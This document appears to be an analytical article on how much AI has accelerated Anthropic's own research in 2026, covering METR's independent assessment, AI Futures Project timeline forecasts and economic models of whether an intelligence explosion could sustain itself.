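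Staff estimates are higher still. Anthropic suggested that its model Mythos made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, this would mean AI assistance was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings. Redwood calls this measure "serial labor acceleration" and thought it very unlikely to have reached four. A METR survey (2026) points to one source of inflation. Respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

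Anthropic was more careful about the speed of its research as a whole. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up the work considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below a factor of two. The company suspected that this estimate was too high rather than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true factor was above two. In September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

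### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on work at the company from mid-August to the end of October. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95%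 confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This measures the speed of improvement. It doesn't mean that Claude answers twice as fast or that each research project takes half as long.

The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

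METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The 12-fold estimate and the measured doubling of research speed don't necessarily conflict. If AI speeds up half of research work 12 times and the other half is waiting, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 times.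 Nobody has measured that share, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The assessment has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it is. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

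Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the decision by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

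Even with these gaps, an estimate from outsiders who saw the internal data is better evidence than a company's own polls. It supports the moderate claim that Anthropic's models are very probably improving faster than before, and that AI is probably the main reason. A factor of two is still far smaller than the models' advantage in writing speed.

### A forecast for 2027

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reacted by sharply shortening their timelines. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), announced on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss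 all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They start from the claim that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives 1.72, which rounds to this figure. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up is also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

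Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times faster is much harder than making employees 1.7 times more productive. By Amdahl's law, if half of research time is spent waiting, the other half has to go 5.7 times faster for research as a whole to go 1.7 times faster.

The date depends on the method. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives the middle of 2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that reached a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median was February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, because the model had not predicted the event the group used to select its runs, and the group could not settle on an explanation for that failure. All the dates also depend on METR's figure, which is uncertain. If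 the true speed-up were 1.3, the surprise that moved the forecast would mostly disappear.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that the change is in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the kind of extrapolation that such forecasts rely on. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about tasks their employees gave to AI, which are messier than those in METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his evidence doesn't contradict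 METR's finding about that company. But it suggests that scores on well-specified tasks can rise faster than the ability to do a researcher's actual work, which is what the forecast for 2027 is about.

### Whether the loop can keep itself going

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. Hiring more people or buying more chips also speeds it up, but the gain lasts only while the company keeps adding them. Economists therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

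Cunningham and colleagues answer with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They consider how a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing needed to train a model of given ability, changes the rate at which researchers find further gains. Part of the effect is direct, because existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The rest passes through AI: better algorithms make more capable models, and these help with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

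direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, algorithms affect capability with an elasticity of 0.8, and capability affects research with an elasticity of 0.5. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up new discoveries by less than 1%, and growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful for research and the elasticity of 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and growth would speed up. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a moderate increase in one elasticity can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

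They roughly calculate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, enough to double it every five points. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, enough to double productivity every eight points. They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, but that the gain per point has been increasing. The 9% is based on engineers' reports about their own work, so errors in those reports affect the estimate. Their paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR's assessment. The assessment doesn't refute it, because AI help can double the pace of progress even if the feedback loop would fade once the numbers of people and chips stopped increasing.

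*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement, a distinction that Amdahl's law also suggests. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and each task gets less computing. An intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

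His model is kinder to automation than Amdahl's law. With unlimited computing and a share α of tasks automated, research can go faster by a factor of at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit, which is 2 for half the tasks and 10 for 90% of them. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370, because people move to the tasks that remain and extra work on some tasks partly compensates for shortages elsewhere.

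He expresses each condition as a return that has to be greater than one. Using METR's time horizons, he estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so it could easily be above or below one. He drew all the uncertain numbers at random many times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws.

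The 49% leaves out some of the most important delays. The only computing in Tadepalli's model is what runs the artificial researchers, and he warns that the model can't show whether shortages of computing for training or experiments would prevent an explosion. Including those shortages could only make an explosion harder. The 49% is therefore better read as the chance that artificial thinking could replace human thinking fast enough for an explosion, assuming nothing else runs short.

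Chan and colleagues cite more favourable estimates for a future in which AI does all the research. In three areas of AI research, the central estimates of the return to research effort were between 1.2 and 1.9. If such returns continued and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast in about a year and a half, and progress that takes a year today would take five weeks. A single large training run can now take three months, so the projection also requires researchers to shorten those runs or do without them.

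Much of the disagreement stems from published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving, which differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's draws, none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish it.
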